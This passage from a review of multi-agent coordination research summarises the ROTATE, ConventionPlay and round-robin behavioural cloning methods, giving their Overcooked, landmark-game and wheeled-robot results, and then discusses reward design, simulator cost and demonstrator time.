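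Wang and colleagues tested the agents in the five original Overcooked kitchens and in an apple-collecting game. For each task they held out 9 to 13 teammates, some hand-written and the rest trained by other methods, and compared each agent's scores with those of approximate best responses. ROTATE had the highest average on five of the six tasks. Its lead over the next-best method was small in Forced Coordination (107.0 points to 103.5) and larger in Cramped Room (175.1 to 145.2).

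ROTATE also had the best score with its least suitable teammate on the same five tasks, which matters more for robustness. But with the hardest teammate in Cramped Room, it reached only 34% of the best response's score, though some shortfall is unavoidable with an unfamiliar teammate.

Wang and colleagues tested the agents with clones trained on recordings of people playing Overcooked, not with people themselves. ROTATE matched or beat the strongest rival method in every kitchen. The agents had never trained on human play, so this is fair evidence that training with deliberately difficult partners can prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones. But the clones have the same weaknesses as other proxy humans, and the method does not steer the teammates it generates towards mistakes that people make.

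### Partners who can adapt too

If an agent trains only with partners who never change their convention, the best it can do is follow theirs. Following works poorly with a partner who is also willing to follow, because the pair may settle on whichever convention comes up first. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares this to two strangers who share several languages and speak some better than others. They would do better to try a few before settling on one.

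The training population has two layers. Agents in the first layer train in self-play from different random starts, and each ends up with one fixed convention. Followers in the second layer each learn to adapt to a limited selection of these agents. Each selection excludes every agent that scores above a chosen cutoff, so that the followers differ in ability. A follower with a low cutoff never learns the highest-scoring conventions.

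The final agent trains with both layers. It has to find out what its partner can do, and the best way is to try the most valuable convention for a while, then the next most valuable if the partner does not follow. In a game where two players have to meet at one of four landmarks, the trained agent headed for the most valuable landmark and then the next, until an adaptable partner joined it. When the partner always went to the same landmark, the agent stopped trying the others and went there too.

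Sriraman and colleagues measured the share of the achievable score that each agent earned with new followers. The figures are percentages.

| Game | Value of the conventions | ConventionPlay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | equal | 89.8 | 87.2 |
| Matching actions | different | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Meeting at a landmark | equal | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Meeting at a landmark | different | 88.8 | 81.1 |

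The method helps mainly in games where some conventions score higher than others. It would therefore add little in the corridor, where both sides are equally good and the agents only need to agree quickly. It may even lower scores when two agents trained this way play together. In the matching game with different values, two copies earned 60.4% of the achievable score, compared with 91.7% for copies of one rival agent. Perhaps each copy keeps trying to lead, although the cause was not examined.

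The new partners were either scripts written to follow the conventions that had appeared in training or followers trained on those scripts. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can find out which of several known conventions a new partner can use. It does not test unknown conventions, and it used no human data or human players.

### Demonstrating among imperfect partners

All the methods so far add practice in simulation. *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the recordings are made. One person has to teach a team of robots but can steer only one at a time. In round-robin behavioural cloning, the person steers one robot for an episode while the others act on what they have learned so far, then moves to the next robot. At regular intervals, each robot's policy trains on the demonstrations the person gave while steering that robot.

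Round-robin cloning changes which situations the demonstrator meets. In ordinary recordings of a skilled team, situation $s$ occurs with frequency $d^{\mu_E,\nu_E}(s)$, where $\nu_E$ is the behaviour of skilled partners. Round-robin cloning replaces $\nu_E$ with $\hat\nu_k$, the behaviour the other robots have learned after $k$ rounds, so the frequency becomes $d^{\mu_E,\hat\nu_k}(s)$. Early on, the other robots get in the way, push too hard or fail to turn up, and the demonstrator has to deal with it.

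For example, if a half-trained partner at the junction fails to yield 20% of the time, ten demonstrations will include at least one failure with probability $1-0.8^{10}\approx89\%$, and a consistent demonstrator will show the clone how to brake when that happens. The expert-query methods described earlier also use partners to create unfamiliar situations, but they train exploring partners to do so, while half-trained partners do it by accident.

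Round-robin cloning prepares the robot for its partners' errors better than for its own. The demonstrator steers the robot throughout the episode, so the recordings do not show how to recover from a mistake that only the clone would make. DAgger would be more useful for learning those recoveries.

In simulation, Mattson and colleagues used a program trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrator. On four tasks for two or three robots, round-robin cloning matched or outperformed cloning from near-perfect demonstrations in which the program controlled the whole team at once. Part of the advantage was unrelated to the partners, since giving each robot its own network substantially improved results on two of the tasks even with the same near-perfect demonstrations.

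Comparing other kinds of partner is more informative. When the robots that nobody was steering stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations, results varied widely between tasks, though random partners occasionally worked as well. This suggests that the demonstrator's partners should try to do the task but do it imperfectly, because they then make mistakes that a learned team will also make.

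The researchers then gave 240 demonstrations per task themselves, using a game controller in simulation, and transferred the resulting policies to three small wheeled robots. In a navigation task, the round-robin team earned 3.25 times the reward of a team that had learned from a person steering all three robots at once. In a block-pushing task, it earned 5.9 times as much. Each figure comes from five starting arrangements, and the navigation difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.08$). The comparison also favoured round-robin cloning because steering three robots with two controllers is very hard, and the person often controlled only one or two properly.

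In every test, the robots worked with the team they had learned with, so the experiments show that a clone copes better with its usual partners' errors but not that it can work with new ones. A partner with a different convention would still be a problem, since one person taught all the robots and presumably passed on the same habits to each.

### Rewards, simulators and human time

Anchored self-play and training with many partners both need a reward, which imitation was meant to avoid. The anchor makes the reward easier to write. Cornelisse and colleagues needed reward terms only for arriving, colliding and leaving the road. GIGAFLOW, a self-play driving system that uses no human data, needed nine separately tuned terms. Chang and colleagues found that with a strong anchor they could also drop the reward for arriving, and realism improved slightly. They still penalised collisions and leaving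 the road, because the anchor alone does not make these rare enough.

A short reward is easier to check than a long one, but the designer still has to set $\lambda$, which controls how far the policy may depart from human habits to increase its reward. The policy can drift to a convention of its own if $\lambda$ is too small, and it copies the anchor's errors along with its habits if $\lambda$ is too large.

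The methods that train with many partners have so far relied on games with a score, which makes it easy to calculate the gap between an agent and a best response. A home kitchen has no score, so someone would first have to decide how much serving soup late matters compared with making a cook repeatedly step aside. ROTATE depends especially heavily on the reward because it uses the reward both to choose partners and to train the agent. If the reward omits something people care about, ROTATE will not search for partners who expose the omission.

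These methods also need a simulator fast enough for a great deal of practice. Practice in driving scenes that consist of boxes on a map takes modest computation, as in the 15-hour run on one graphics card. ROTATE needs more because it trains a new teammate and a new best response from scratch in every round. The driving policies could not practice on public roads because they begin by driving almost at random.

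Round-robin cloning needs no reward, but it uses more of the demonstrator's time. With three robots, 240 episodes give each robot only 80 demonstrations, and a demonstrator must return each time the policies have trained on the latest data. Mattson and colleagues did not measure how tiring this is. By contrast, Cornelisse and colleagues used half an hour of existing driving data.

Demonstrations take longer to collect, but they show what a person would do when a partner misbehaves. A simulator can provide that evidence only if its reward captures everything that matters in the situation. A crash penalty is enough to teach a car to brake for a driver who fails to yield. A few demonstrations might also teach it whether to wave the other driver through, sound the horn or wait, which the penalty does not.
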